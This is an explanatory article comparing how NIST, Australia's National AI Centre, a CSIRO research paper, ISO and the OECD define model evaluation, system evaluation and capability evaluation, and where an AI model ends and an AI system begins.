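# Model evaluation, system evaluation and capability evaluation in AI standards

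## The basic words and the documents that define them

In artificial intelligence (AI), evaluation means determining whether, or how far, a technology meets stated criteria. Developers evaluate their products before release, buyers evaluate vendors' products, and government institutes evaluate the most advanced products for dangers to the public. Standards bodies and these institutes use the word for at least three activities. Model evaluation assesses an AI model against set criteria or benchmarks. System evaluation assesses whether a whole AI system works correctly in use. Capability evaluation finds out what a model or system can do, including abilities that nobody planned. The explicit three-way split comes from Australian government guidance and a research paper it draws on. It is not an agreed definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

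Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its AI assistant for drafting discharge letters "was evaluated". The vendor may mean that the language model inside the assistant scored 91% on a published set of medical exam questions. It may mean instead that twenty doctors used the finished assistant for a month and compared its letters with their own, or that a team of specialists spent two weeks trying to get dangerous help out of the model, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. Any one of these could have happened without the other two. A high exam score doesn't show whether the assistant copies the right dose from the patient's record, and a good month on the wards doesn't show whether the model can be made to explain how to grow a pathogen.

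### Model, system and benchmark

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, consists of an architecture (how the units connect) and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary written by experts, lists typical tasks: classifying an image, predicting the next word in a sequence and selecting a robot's next action.

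An AI system is one or more models together with the other parts needed for use, such as an interface, data sources, tools and filters. The hospital's doctors use the model only as part of a system that also includes a screen, a connection to the patient records, a set of fixed instructions sent to the model with every request, and a filter on its output.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or systems. The vendor's 91% is a benchmark score, so strictly it describes performance only on the questions in that set. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now separates accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two figures can differ, and each needs its own calculation.

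### Evaluation, verification, validation and testing

NIST's *Outline* (2025) is a plan for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST released it on 29 July 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's client notice, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). The core of the outline is a table that defines each of the four terms, gives an example and shows how the term relates to the others.

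Evaluation is the broadest concept. NIST defines it as a quantitative or qualitative determination of whether, or to what extent, a target meets or exceeds a set of characteristics or criteria. The evaluator must define and document the objectives, requirements or metrics, and must use a clear, documented methodology. Trying out a chatbot informally and forming a good impression of it would not qualify. NIST's example is an organization that compares software vendors to find the best one for its needs.

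Verification is a type of evaluation meant to establish that a product meets its specification. In NIST's example, a software provider seeks verification that the AI system it built meets the client's specification.

The goal of validation is to establish that the product meets the needs of its intended use. An organization that buys an AI system validates it by checking that it meets the organization's business needs. The hospital's assistant could pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the contract required letters of under 300 words, in English, with the diagnosis in the first line, and the assistant produces them. If family doctors need the changes in medication first, and the contract left that out, the letters meet the specification but not the doctors' needs.

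NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the particular organization. A model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the developer's technical insight. So a vendor that says "validated" without knowing the hospital is probably claiming more than it can support.

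Testing, finally, is one method of evaluation among many. It is the strictly specified determination of one or more measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. NIST's examples are counting how many inputs from a given dataset draw the expected response from an AI system, and sending the system many queries at once to see how it performs under load. The first of these is in effect a benchmark run. What testing leaves out is easiest to see with user satisfaction. An evaluator can break satisfaction down into fine-grained metrics and measure them automatically, which is testing, or can leave the concept whole and survey the users. NIST counts the survey as a legitimate way to evaluate, at some likely cost in precision and reliability. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "test data", meaning inputs that they kept out of training. NIST regards that overlap of words as harmless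 so long as readers can tell the two uses apart.)

Verification and validation are goals, while testing is a method, so one activity can be both testing and verification, or both testing and validation. If the hospital's contract requires the assistant to score at least 90% on the medical exam questions, running those questions is a test for verification. The hospital could also write its own questions from last year's cases to learn whether the assistant suits its wards, and running those would be a test for validation.

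The scheme therefore sorts evaluations by purpose and method. It does not distinguish evaluations of a bare model from those of a whole system, or checks for an expected quality from searches for unexpected abilities. The hospital's three possible meanings of "was evaluated" differ in just those two respects, so knowing that the vendor "performed testing" would do little to narrow them down.

### What the outline leaves undefined

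NIST's list of terms it plans to define includes testing, evaluation, verification, validation, validity, reliability and measurement error, but not model evaluation, system evaluation or capability evaluation. The omission may mean little, since NIST introduces the list with "at least" and intends to define further terms as the text needs them.

The difference between a model and a system comes up elsewhere in the outline. NIST warns that an organization that tries to assess a system's security by examining only the model will get findings that do not reflect system security, because they leave out the infrastructure around the model. It also points out that engineers usually evaluate the parts of a complex product separately and then evaluate their integration, and that this works badly for many AI systems, whose models behave unpredictably and whose parts influence one another in several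 directions. These passages give a good reason to distinguish model evaluation from system evaluation, but NIST does not name the two.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, objected in its comment on the outline that NIST refers to both models and systems without explicitly defining either, and does not directly address how evaluating one may differ from evaluating the other. The Forum argued that companies deploying a system typically add safeguards to the underlying model, so the system often behaves differently from the model and needs different evaluation. Some risks also depend on context, and an evaluator can assess them meaningfully only in the finished application.

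A second point in the same comment concerns the definition of evaluation itself. The Forum gives the example of a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Its inputs and outputs are tightly constrained and its risks are well understood, so specifying what it must achieve is fairly simple. The capabilities and risks of a general-purpose model are far harder to specify in advance. NIST's definition requires defined criteria, which an evaluator has trouble supplying without yet knowing what a model can do.

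Hugging Face (2025), which hosts over two million public models, made a related complaint. It argued that evaluation is broader than the four TEVV activities, and that NIST should present TEVV as one part of a wider set of practices that also includes benchmarking, safety evaluations under adversarial conditions, measurement of latent abilities, exploratory probing for unexpected behaviour, and studies of real-world impact.

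Part of that complaint from Hugging Face seems mistaken. NIST's concept of evaluation is broad enough to include benchmarking. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which announced a separate draft on running benchmarks, treats automated benchmarking as one type of evaluation. Impact studies also fit, provided that somebody states what impact they are looking for. Exploratory probing is harder to fit. "Find out whether this model can help a novice grow a pathogen" is arguably a documented objective, which is all the definition requires, but this works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. For behaviour that nobody has thought of, the evaluator can document the search but can write the criterion only after finding something. Hugging Face has a point here, and the outline does not address it.

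It is not yet clear whether NIST will meet it in the full text. The comment period for the outline ended on 12 September 2025. In the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the NIST official who leads this work, described the agency as still drafting concrete text from its outlines and the feedback. On 30 July 2026, NIST's project page still listed only a "draft outline" for TEVV. The project's first full draft covered a different subject, the public documentation of models and datasets (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026).

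A week later NIST published a long-form draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which is easy to confuse with the planned standard but is a separate document. It presents a four-stage method for organizations to build their own assessments of AI systems. The first item on which NIST asked for comments was the definition and use of the terms testing, evaluation, validation and verification, so a year after the outline the agency did not consider even these four terms settled.

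### When an evaluation is a set of questions

"Evaluation" also commonly means a set of tasks presented to a model, a sense independent of those above. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* on automated evaluation (July 2026) defines the word this way in its glossary. Government bodies from ten members, including Australia, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, produced the document jointly. In its terms, several evaluations make up a "testing run". The Network notes in a footnote that others often call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole.

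A team might give a model one set of chemistry questions, one of programming problems and one of hacking exercises. Under the Network's glossary, the team has run three evaluations in one testing run. Many researchers would call this one evaluation with three benchmarks. In NIST's vocabulary, these are three tests, which become part of an evaluation once somebody compares the results with stated criteria. A company that advertises "forty evaluations" may therefore have done forty separate studies or used a script to run forty question sets overnight.

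The Network also uses "capability evaluation" broadly, for tests that measure a model's performance on certain tasks. The vendor's medical exam would count as one. Elsewhere the term often refers specifically to tests that look for hidden or dangerous capabilities, which the exam did not do.

Benchmarks have limits whichever vocabulary is used. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) summarizes NIST's view that they work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve a human during the work. Drafting a discharge letter that a doctor then corrects has much in common with the second group.

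### What standing each document has

The definitions come from documents that differ widely in authority. None of these documents has legal force on its own, but they gain it when a law, contract or procurement rule refers to them.

International standards from ISO and its partner body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have the broadest agreement behind them. A joint subcommittee called SC 42 handles most of their work on AI. National committees bring proposals to it, and experts then negotiate the text until they reach consensus, a process that NIST calls rigorous and sometimes lengthy. NIST takes its own definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management, and bases its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family, which covers conformity assessment. Its table of definitions cites no ISO source for evaluation, the word on which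 the other three depend.

ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing technically, or when agreement on a full standard looks possible later but not yet. A committee has approved the definitions in it, but they are likely to be revised.

A NIST draft is one agency's proposal, open for comment. The TEVV outline is part of NIST's project to write "zero drafts", which are texts it writes for others to take over. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it as a new project and SC 42 would have to accept it, after which NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. It would be wrong to quote the outline as "the ISO definition", since the draft is unfinished and SC 42 has not accepted it. NIST is also drafting guidance under its own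 name, such as the documents on benchmarks and on the TEVV-Athlon.

In these drafts, NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, but the new term does not mean a more powerful class of technology. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) explains that NIST made the change because an executive order of September 2026 prescribes the term for federal agencies. The term therefore appears in the title of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request of 24 November for comments on another evaluation draft. An uplift study measures how much AI adds to a person's ability to carry out a task.

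Government guidance sets out how a government's own agencies, or the companies it addresses, should carry out a task. A government can require its agencies to follow the guidance, but its influence on others depends on its quality. Its definitions apply for the purposes of that guidance. The Network's document is also guidance, backed by several governments and written for third-party evaluators.

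A research paper can define a term however its authors choose, but the definition commits only them. Peer review may check the paper's argument, but it does not make the definition anyone's policy. A government can give the definition official standing by adopting it, which is how the three-way split entered Australian guidance.

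## The Australian definitions and the paper behind them

The three-way split entered government guidance in September 2024, in the glossary of the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* from the National AI Centre, part of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The centre wrote the standard mainly for organizations that use AI in their products and services, and following it is optional.

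### One entry, three definitions

Under the heading "Evaluation", the National AI Centre first defines the term generally, as the process of assessing something "against specific criteria", with or without running it. An engineer who reads an AI product's code without running it is therefore still evaluating the product. The forms of evaluation the Centre lists are model and system evaluation, capability evaluation, benchmarking, testing, verification, validation, risk assessment and impact assessment.

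The entry defines three of these. Model evaluation assesses an AI model against "predefined specific criteria or general benchmarks", to which the Centre adds "beyond accuracy" in brackets. System evaluation assesses the "functional accuracy/correctness and quality" of an AI system against similar criteria or benchmarks. Capability evaluation is a comprehensive assessment of the overall capabilities of a model or system, whether planned or "unplanned, emerging, or dangerous". The Centre contrasts it with model and system evaluation, which are task-focused. Capability evaluation is meant to cover the full range of what an AI can do, including how it might adapt beyond its initial training and what risks might arise when it acts autonomously.

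With these terms, the hospital's vendor could say whether it meant model evaluation (the exam score), system evaluation (the doctors' month) or capability evaluation (the specialists' two weeks).

The glossary also has a column for sources, which applies only "if applicable". The Centre credits ISO for its definition of an AI model, the OECD for AI system and NIST for measurement. It lists no source for evaluation, nor for verification, validation and many other terms. The Centre explains elsewhere that it chose the standard's technical language because it aligns with international standards. A reader who knows this could easily assume that the definition of evaluation comes from ISO, but nothing in the glossary supports that.

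### Where the wording came from

*Towards AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) appeared five months before the standard and contains a table of definitions with many of the same phrases in the same order. Boming Xia, Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and Zhenchang Xing, who wrote the paper, work at Data61, a research unit of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The Centre knew some of this group's work in 2024, because the glossary credits "Qinghua et al." (apparently Lu, by given name) for its definition of responsible AI. A year later, the National AI Centre credited the paper itself in the standard's successor, *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which lists "Xia et.al 2024" as the source beside "Evaluation" and links to the paper's first version. Data61's Privacy Technology Group worked closely with the Centre on that successor, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI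 Centre (NAIC)*.

Xia and colleagues wanted to reconcile the vocabularies of three communities. AI researchers concentrate on models, software engineers on the quality of whole systems, and governance specialists on risks to people and society. All three use words like "evaluation", "testing" and "validation", but mean different things by them. To a machine-learning engineer, "validating" a model means checking a newly trained version on data reserved for the purpose, which can be done in an afternoon without consulting users. A software engineer uses the word much as NIST does.

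The authors also complained that evaluators focus too much on models. In their example of a self-driving car, a good score for the model that recognizes objects during parking doesn't show that the car is safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. A model's access to tools and the safeguards around it also differ between deployments, which further complicates evaluation.

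The paper's taxonomy separates evaluation of the components (the data, the model, the safeguards, and non-AI parts such as the interface) from evaluation of the whole system. For both models and systems, it then separates narrow AI, built for a specific task, from general AI, which handles many tasks, including some its developers never intended. An evaluator of narrow AI examines how accurately it does its task, along with quality and risk attributes such as robustness, security and fairness. For a whole system, quality also includes usability and maintainability. General AI needs all of this plus an evaluation of capability, which covers broad abilities such as reasoning and learning.

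The paper is short, and its taxonomy has gaps. It calls the integration of AI and non-AI components critical but leaves it out of scope, which is odd for a paper that argues for looking beyond the model. It defines benchmarks as public datasets and metrics, but later gives the EU's AI Act and a software-quality standard as examples, and neither is a dataset. The paper is useful as a first attempt at a common vocabulary, but it probably needed some editing before it could serve as a government's definitions.

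### What the government changed

The Centre did edit it, twice. The general definition of evaluation survived almost word for word, but the three narrower ones changed.

| Term | Xia and colleagues, April 2024 | National AI Centre, September 2024 | National AI Centre, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Set criteria or general benchmarks, "beyond accuracy"; includes model capability evaluation | Set criteria or general benchmarks, "beyond accuracy" | Set criteria or general benchmarks |
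| System evaluation | Set criteria or general benchmarks, "beyond functional accuracy/correctness"; includes system capability evaluation | Correctness and quality, against set criteria or general benchmarks, "beyond model and correctness/accuracy" | Set criteria or general benchmarks |
| Capability evaluation | Overall capabilities of general AI, "beyond functions" | Overall capabilities of any AI model or system, in contrast to task-focused evaluation | Overall capabilities of any AI model or system |

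In the paper, capability evaluation is part of model evaluation when it tests a model, and part of system evaluation when it tests a system. In 2024, the Centre replaced this nesting with a contrast between the terms. Suppose a team attacks a language model for a week to see whether it can be made to write malware. Xia and colleagues would call this both a capability evaluation and a model evaluation. A reader of the 2024 glossary would call it a capability evaluation and would expect "model evaluation" to mean something more task-focused. A company that reports "three model evaluations" may therefore have done different work depending on which text it follows. Like the paper, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, includes capability evaluation in model evaluation. It lists dangerous-capability evaluations and benchmarking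 among the "model evaluations" that safety institutes and AI laboratories conduct.

The Centre also dropped the restriction to general AI. Xia and colleagues exclude narrow AI from capability evaluation, presumably because a model built for one task has few abilities left to discover. The Centre's version seems better, because a narrow model that proposes drug molecules could perhaps also propose poisons, and an evaluation should check for that. Xia and colleagues themselves count "highly capable Narrow AI" among the advanced systems that make safety evaluation urgent, even though their definition of capability evaluation excludes it.

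Some of the new material in the 2024 entry came from the paper. The clause about an AI adapting or evolving beyond its training is missing from the paper's table of terms, but a close variant appears in the discussion below the table, so the Centre evidently drew on both.

### "Beyond correctness"

Under the 2024 definition, system evaluation assesses an AI system's functional correctness (roughly, whether it gives correct results in use) "beyond" correctness. This is hard to read literally, because the definition contradicts itself if "beyond" means "other than".

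A comparison with the paper suggests how this happened. Xia and colleagues wrote only that system evaluation uses criteria "beyond functional accuracy/correctness". By "beyond" they plainly mean "not only", since they explain elsewhere that evaluation should extend past statistical accuracy to correctness, quality, risk and capability. The Centre then added correctness and quality as the things being assessed but kept the bracketed phrase, so its definition treats correctness as both something to assess and something to go beyond.

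Read as "not only", the definition makes sense. It means evaluating the whole system, not just the model, for correct results and other qualities. On this reading, the bracket adds almost nothing to the words "and quality". The definition joins accuracy and correctness with a slash, but the authors meant different things by them. In their usage, accuracy is how well an AI achieves its task, while correctness concerns the whole system's operation. A translation program that translated every sentence faithfully but lost the last page of the document would have excellent accuracy but would not be working correctly.

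### Two questions, four combinations

The three terms distinguish evaluations in two ways. "Model" and "system" name what is being assessed. "Capability" refers to the scope of the evaluation, that is, whether the evaluator checks set criteria or tries to find out the AI's overall abilities. Either scope can apply to a model or a system, which gives four cases.

| | Against set criteria | Overall abilities, including unplanned ones |
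|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Engineers score a car's object-recognition model on labelled pictures of parking spaces. | Testers probe a bare language model for hazardous behaviour that its developer never intended. |
| **System** | Engineers check that the finished car parks, steers precisely and avoids obstacles. | Testers give the language model web access and other tools, and find out what it can do with them that it could not do alone. |

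The Centre has three names for these four cases. "Model evaluation" and "system evaluation" cover the left-hand column, and "capability evaluation" covers both cells on the right. Xia and colleagues call the right-hand cells "model capability evaluation" and "system capability evaluation". These longer names are worth keeping because the researchers expect safeguards, tools and users to change what a system can do compared with the model inside it. A report of a "capability evaluation" is therefore incomplete until it states whether the testers examined the model or the system.

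Every cell except the top left has a clear counterpart in the practices that the National AI Centre recommends in its 2025 guidance. The Centre asks organizations to define acceptance criteria that reflect the intended use and to test against them before deployment (bottom left). It also says that developers of general-purpose AI should evaluate "model behaviours beyond intended use cases" (top right) and report dangerous and emerging capabilities in the context of tool access and agent design (bottom right).

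The columns are less clearly separated than the rows. Xia and colleagues begin a capability evaluation with benchmarks, to get a baseline, and then turn to red teaming, in which people try to make the AI misbehave. Benchmarks consist of predetermined tasks, so the first stage of a capability evaluation can look exactly like an entry in the left-hand column.

### Criteria for abilities that nobody specified

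The general definition requires assessment "against specific criteria". The Centre lists capability evaluation among the activities that satisfy this definition, yet capability evaluation includes a search for unplanned and emerging abilities, and an evaluator cannot write a criterion for something nobody has thought of. Exploratory probing is hard to fit under NIST's definition for the same reason.

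Most of the Centre's 2025 examples of safety evaluations have subjects that an evaluator can choose in advance: offensive cyber capabilities, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and resistance to manipulated prompts. The general definition covers these evaluations but does not cover discoveries made by chance.

Suppose the specialists are testing whether the hospital's assistant can help with pathogens. By chance they notice that, after reading a few old letters, it can imitate a particular doctor well enough to forge a prescription request. They have learned something important about what the assistant can do, which is the purpose of a capability evaluation. But none of their criteria concerned forgery, so they did not learn this by assessing the assistant against a criterion.

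Unlike NIST's outline, the Australian entry names capability evaluation as a case that its definition covers, so the conflict lies within a single definition. The conflict originates in the paper, which also contains a second version of it. Xia and colleagues define testing as a check for "expected behaviours" in test cases with expected outcomes, and they classify red teaming as testing, but they then rely on red teaming to discover unintended behaviour. This can work for a known danger, where the expected outcome is that the model refuses, but testers can't specify an expected outcome for a danger they don't know about.

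Two readings might resolve the problem with the definition. The criteria could apply to the search rather than to what it finds, and specify how many hours the testers spend, which tools the AI gets and which subjects they explore. The specialists' work would then count as an evaluation, but there would still be no pass or fail threshold for the forgery. Alternatively, discovery could count as preparation, with evaluation beginning only after somebody writes a criterion for forgery and tests for it. That preserves the general definition but excludes the part of capability evaluation that most distinguishes it from the other two kinds. The Centre has adopted neither reading. Evaluators do have open-ended methods for such searches.

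The word "comprehensive" also needs caution, because the Centre states in the same guidance that evaluating every possible use of general-purpose AI is impossible. A comprehensive assessment of overall capabilities can therefore only be an aim, and an evaluator who reports having completed one is claiming too much.

### The current text, and whether ISO has one

The Centre published the *Guidance for AI Adoption* on 21 October 2025 as the first update of the standard. It condensed the standard's ten recommended practices, called "guardrails", into six and now addresses developers as well as organizations that use AI. A copy on the government's AI website in July 2026 has the same evaluation entry as the original release.

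The new entry is shorter and mostly clearer. The Centre removed all the "beyond" phrases, which also removed the contradiction about correctness. But it deleted the mention of functional correctness and quality as well, so its definitions of model evaluation and system evaluation now differ only in the word "model" or "system". Anyone who cites Australian guidance for the idea that system evaluation concerns functional correctness is citing the 2024 glossary. The Centre also dropped the contrast between capability evaluation and task-focused evaluation and did not restore the paper's nesting, so the relation between the three terms is unspecified. It kept the requirement of "specific criteria".

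Other parts of the Australian government don't necessarily use the split. The Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for the government's own use of AI includes a list of key terms, which takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI. The list has no entry for any kind of evaluation.

A web search finds no ISO definition of "capability evaluation". This is weak evidence that none exists, because ISO keeps its definitions in its own database, the Online Browsing Platform, and an ordinary search engine may miss entries there. Two ISO projects are related to the subject. One is ISO/IEC 42102, a draft standard that provides descriptors for characterizing the methods and capabilities of AI systems. Its stated purpose is to help different parties describe a system consistently, which is different from providing a method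 for finding out what the system can do.

The other ISO project uses "capability" in a different sense. It concerns the assessment of "AI process capability", which is how well an organization carries out the processes of an AI system's life cycle. A company that builds only simple AI systems, such as spam filters, could still score highly.

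## Where the model ends and the system begins

In the current Australian guidance, the definitions of model evaluation and system evaluation differ only in the words "model" and "system", so they are only as clear as the boundary between a model and a system, which official definitions leave vague. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compiles the wording of dozens of definitions, including those of ISO and the OECD, and proposes a sharper boundary. If that boundary is right, an evaluator can't run a model without building at least a small system around it.

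### The ISO and OECD definitions

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines a model (entry 3.1.23) as a representation, whether "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical", of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data. The committee took this definition from a 2006 standard and added "or data". The definition is broad enough to include a plastic skeleton in an anatomy classroom, since the skeleton is a physical representation of an entity.

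It is less clear what a chatbot's language model represents. After its initial training, it arguably represents the text it was trained on. Developers then train it further for a particular purpose, such as being a helpful and inoffensive assistant. As Sun and colleagues point out, this fine-tuning makes it a worse representation of the original text, yet nobody considers it less of a model.

The vocabulary also defines a machine learning model (3.3.7) as a "mathematical construct" that generates an inference or prediction from input data. This definition fits a language model better. But neither entry lists a model's parts, so it remains unclear whether the fixed instructions that the hospital's assistant sends with every request are part of the model.

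An AI system (3.1.4) is an "engineered system that generates outputs", such as content, forecasts or decisions, for human-defined objectives. According to a later clause of the standard, AI systems contain a model, but the definition doesn't specify what else they must contain. A language model is engineered and generates content, so a bare model might count as an AI system under this definition.

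The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. Under the revised definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

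This also leaves the status of a bare model unclear. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines an "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the same words that the OECD uses for an AI system. The OECD's explanatory memorandum, however, describes the model separately, as a core component that a system uses to make inferences. The model's parameters change while developers build it and usually stay fixed after deployment. But the memorandum acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist", and it intentionally excludes questions of liability.

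A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), would add an entry for "AI model" to ISO's vocabulary, defining it as a "model used in an AI system". This doesn't settle where the model ends, because the definition of a system leaves the boundary open too. ISO's technical specification on testing AI defines an AI model differently, as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". Voting on the draft amendment closed in November 2025, and it was still unpublished in April 2026. A project page from the German standards institute, DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, dates the start of a second amendment to 26 October 2025, before the vote on the first had closed.

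One of the four topics NIST offered for its zero drafts, the terminology of AI system designs and architectures, could have helped clarify the boundary between model and system. A possible aim was a shared understanding of a system's components and how they relate. NIST chose two other topics for the pilot, but may return to this one if it extends the project.

### Where the definitions come from

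Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 that discuss the definition of an AI model, an AI system or a near-synonym. They screened 896 records and included 37, although their abstract calls the work a systematic review of 896 papers. They also read more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents. Across both searches, they counted 83 instances of definitions for "AI system" and related terms, and 43 for "AI model" and related terms.

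These counts are rough because some definitions appear in both searches, and many that look independent are copies or paraphrases. The academic search also covered only English, and some ISO standards were behind a paywall. Still, the ratio of almost two system definitions to each model definition fits the history, since regulators dealt with whole systems first. Definitions of a model are often derivative, and some documents define a "general-purpose AI model" without first defining an AI model.

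The researchers found that most official definitions of an AI system derive from the OECD's. The OECD took its framework from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. NIST states that it adapted its definition from the OECD and ISO. The Council of Europe says that it based the definition in its AI convention on the OECD's revised text. The European Union's final wording also converged with the OECD's, although the influence went both ways, because the OECD revised its definition with the EU's draft law in mind.

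The finding seems well supported for "AI system" but less so for "AI model", and the evidence is weaker for ISO. An annex of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) maps ISO's AI system life cycle to the OECD's, which shows contact between the two bodies but not that one definition came from the other. ISO took its definition of a model from its own older standard.

The OECD's use of "model" also changed. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. A household robot's model might predict that milk in a closed fridge will spoil, while another part of the robot decides to throw the milk away. In 2019 the OECD kept these functions separate. The model represented the environment, and "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs.

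In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and replaced "operational logic" with "AI model", but its written definition still described a representation of the environment. Its 2024 memorandum used "model" in at least five ways, including a representation, a component of the system and a function from inputs to outputs.

If a model turns all of a system's inputs into all of its outputs, it is hard to distinguish from the system, and a test of the model would already be a test of the system. An unclear boundary between the two does little harm in a non-binding recommendation, but it causes trouble once a law assigns different duties to model makers and system makers.

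### Drawing the line at trained parameters

Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition, limited to neural networks. An AI model is "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact specification of how to compute with those parameters. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

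Under one test, something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Architecture is an exception: it counts as part of the model even though it isn't a set of trained parameters, because the parameters can't produce an output without it.

Applied to a language-model product like the hospital's assistant, the test gives these results:

| Part | What it is | Part of the model? |
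|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusted | Yes |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra trained numbers, attached to weights that stay unchanged | Yes |
| System prompt | Fixed instructions that accompany every request | No |
| Retrieved documents | Patient records that the software looks up and adds to the request | No |
| Temperature | A setting that affects which word the model's output yields next | No |
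| Output filter | Software that checks or changes the reply before the doctor sees it | In some cases |

An adapter is part of the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and doesn't work alone. A vendor that trains one on the hospital's old letters has changed the model, and the 91% exam score applies only to the earlier version. A vendor that only rewrites the system prompt changes the system but not the model.

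That distinction doesn't depend on how much the behaviour changes. A new system prompt could make a cautious assistant reckless, while an adapter might only make it use the hospital's abbreviations. The researchers note that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour, while a much larger change to its parameters may have less effect. They leave open how much modification turns an existing model into a new one.

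The system prompt is outside the model because it is text with no trained parameters. The paper is less clear about whether the prompt is a component of the system. It classifies the prompt as an input in its tables, but describes a stored prompt as a possible core component in the discussion. This inconsistency doesn't affect identifying which model was tested, but it matters when an evaluator has to list the parts of a system.

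Retrieved documents are data, so they aren't part of the model either. The database that holds them may be part of the system if the developer builds it in, though the paper lists this as an unresolved question. The paper does place training data within the scope of the model, because that data shaped the parameters. If a patient asks the hospital to remove her old letter from the database, somebody can delete it. But if the vendor used the letter for fine-tuning, its influence is spread across the parameters and remains after the original is deleted.

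Output filters are the hardest component to classify. A filter that blocks a list of forbidden words has no trained parameters and is clearly outside the model. But many filters are neural networks, and for these the paper's tables list "maybe" or "yes in some cases". Later, in its recommendations for the EU, the paper calls filters system-level components without that qualification.

The paper's rule for products with several trained parts could settle this. Parts belong to one model if they work together to produce a single inference and can't produce it separately. By that rule, a trained filter that can judge any piece of text by itself is a second model within the same system. Systems with several models are fairly common. The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the example of a voice translator with three models, one to transcribe speech, one to translate the text and one to produce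 the spoken translation.

### Every executed test runs a system

On Sun and colleagues' definition, a language model is in practice a set of numbers and a specification for computing with them. To test it by running it, an evaluator needs some way to put a question in and get an answer out. That is an interface, and a model with an interface and the configuration connecting them is an AI system. The researchers don't draw the conclusion themselves, but it follows that every executed "model test" runs at least a minimal system. (EU law likewise treats a model without further components as something less than a system.)

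The vendor's exam score depends partly on software outside the model. To get the score, an engineer had to write a script that put each question to the model in a particular form, chose the settings and found the answer in the reply. Suppose the options are A to E, the correct answer is D, and the script takes the first capital letter in that range as the model's answer. If the model replies "Based on the symptoms, the answer is D", the script records B and marks the reply wrong, even though the model selected the right option.

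The score therefore measures the small system that the engineer built. To conclude from it that the model can answer 91% of these questions, the evaluator has to assume that the script, the wording and the settings didn't distort the result much, which may well be true.

Some evaluations avoid the problem because they don't run the model. An engineer can inspect the architecture, or check that the weights on the hospital's server are identical to the ones the hospital approved. This still counts as evaluation under the Australian definition. Looking inside a running model doesn't avoid the problem, because its activations (the intermediate results of the computation) depend on the input as well as the parameters, so somebody still has to supply an input.

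Lee Sharkey and colleagues use a different definition from the one behind this argument. Their 2024 framework for AI auditing, which Sun and colleagues quote, treats a bare model as an AI system with no other system parameters, such as a retrieval database. Under that definition, every model test is a system test. This makes little difference to the evaluator, because the script can still misread the answer.

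### Does a fixed, minimal interface solve the problem?

A score obtained through an interface can still reasonably be attributed to the model, just as a weight read from a scale is attributed to the patient. Evaluators could use one plain interface for every model, with the same wording and settings, no tools and no retrieved documents. Any difference in scores beyond chance should then come from the models.

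This seems nearly right for a narrow model. Two competent engineers testing the pneumonia classifier would probably build much the same interface, so it is fairly safe to draw conclusions about the model from the test results.

Evaluators have more to choose when they test a language model, and the same interface may not suit every model equally well. If the test script accepts only a single letter as a response, a model that works best when it reasons at length before answering will score lower than it could, and its score will reflect the interface as well as the model. There is also no obvious minimal interface, because the temperature must have some value and leaving the system prompt empty is itself a choice. An empty prompt may be unnatural for a model whose developers expect it always to have instructions.

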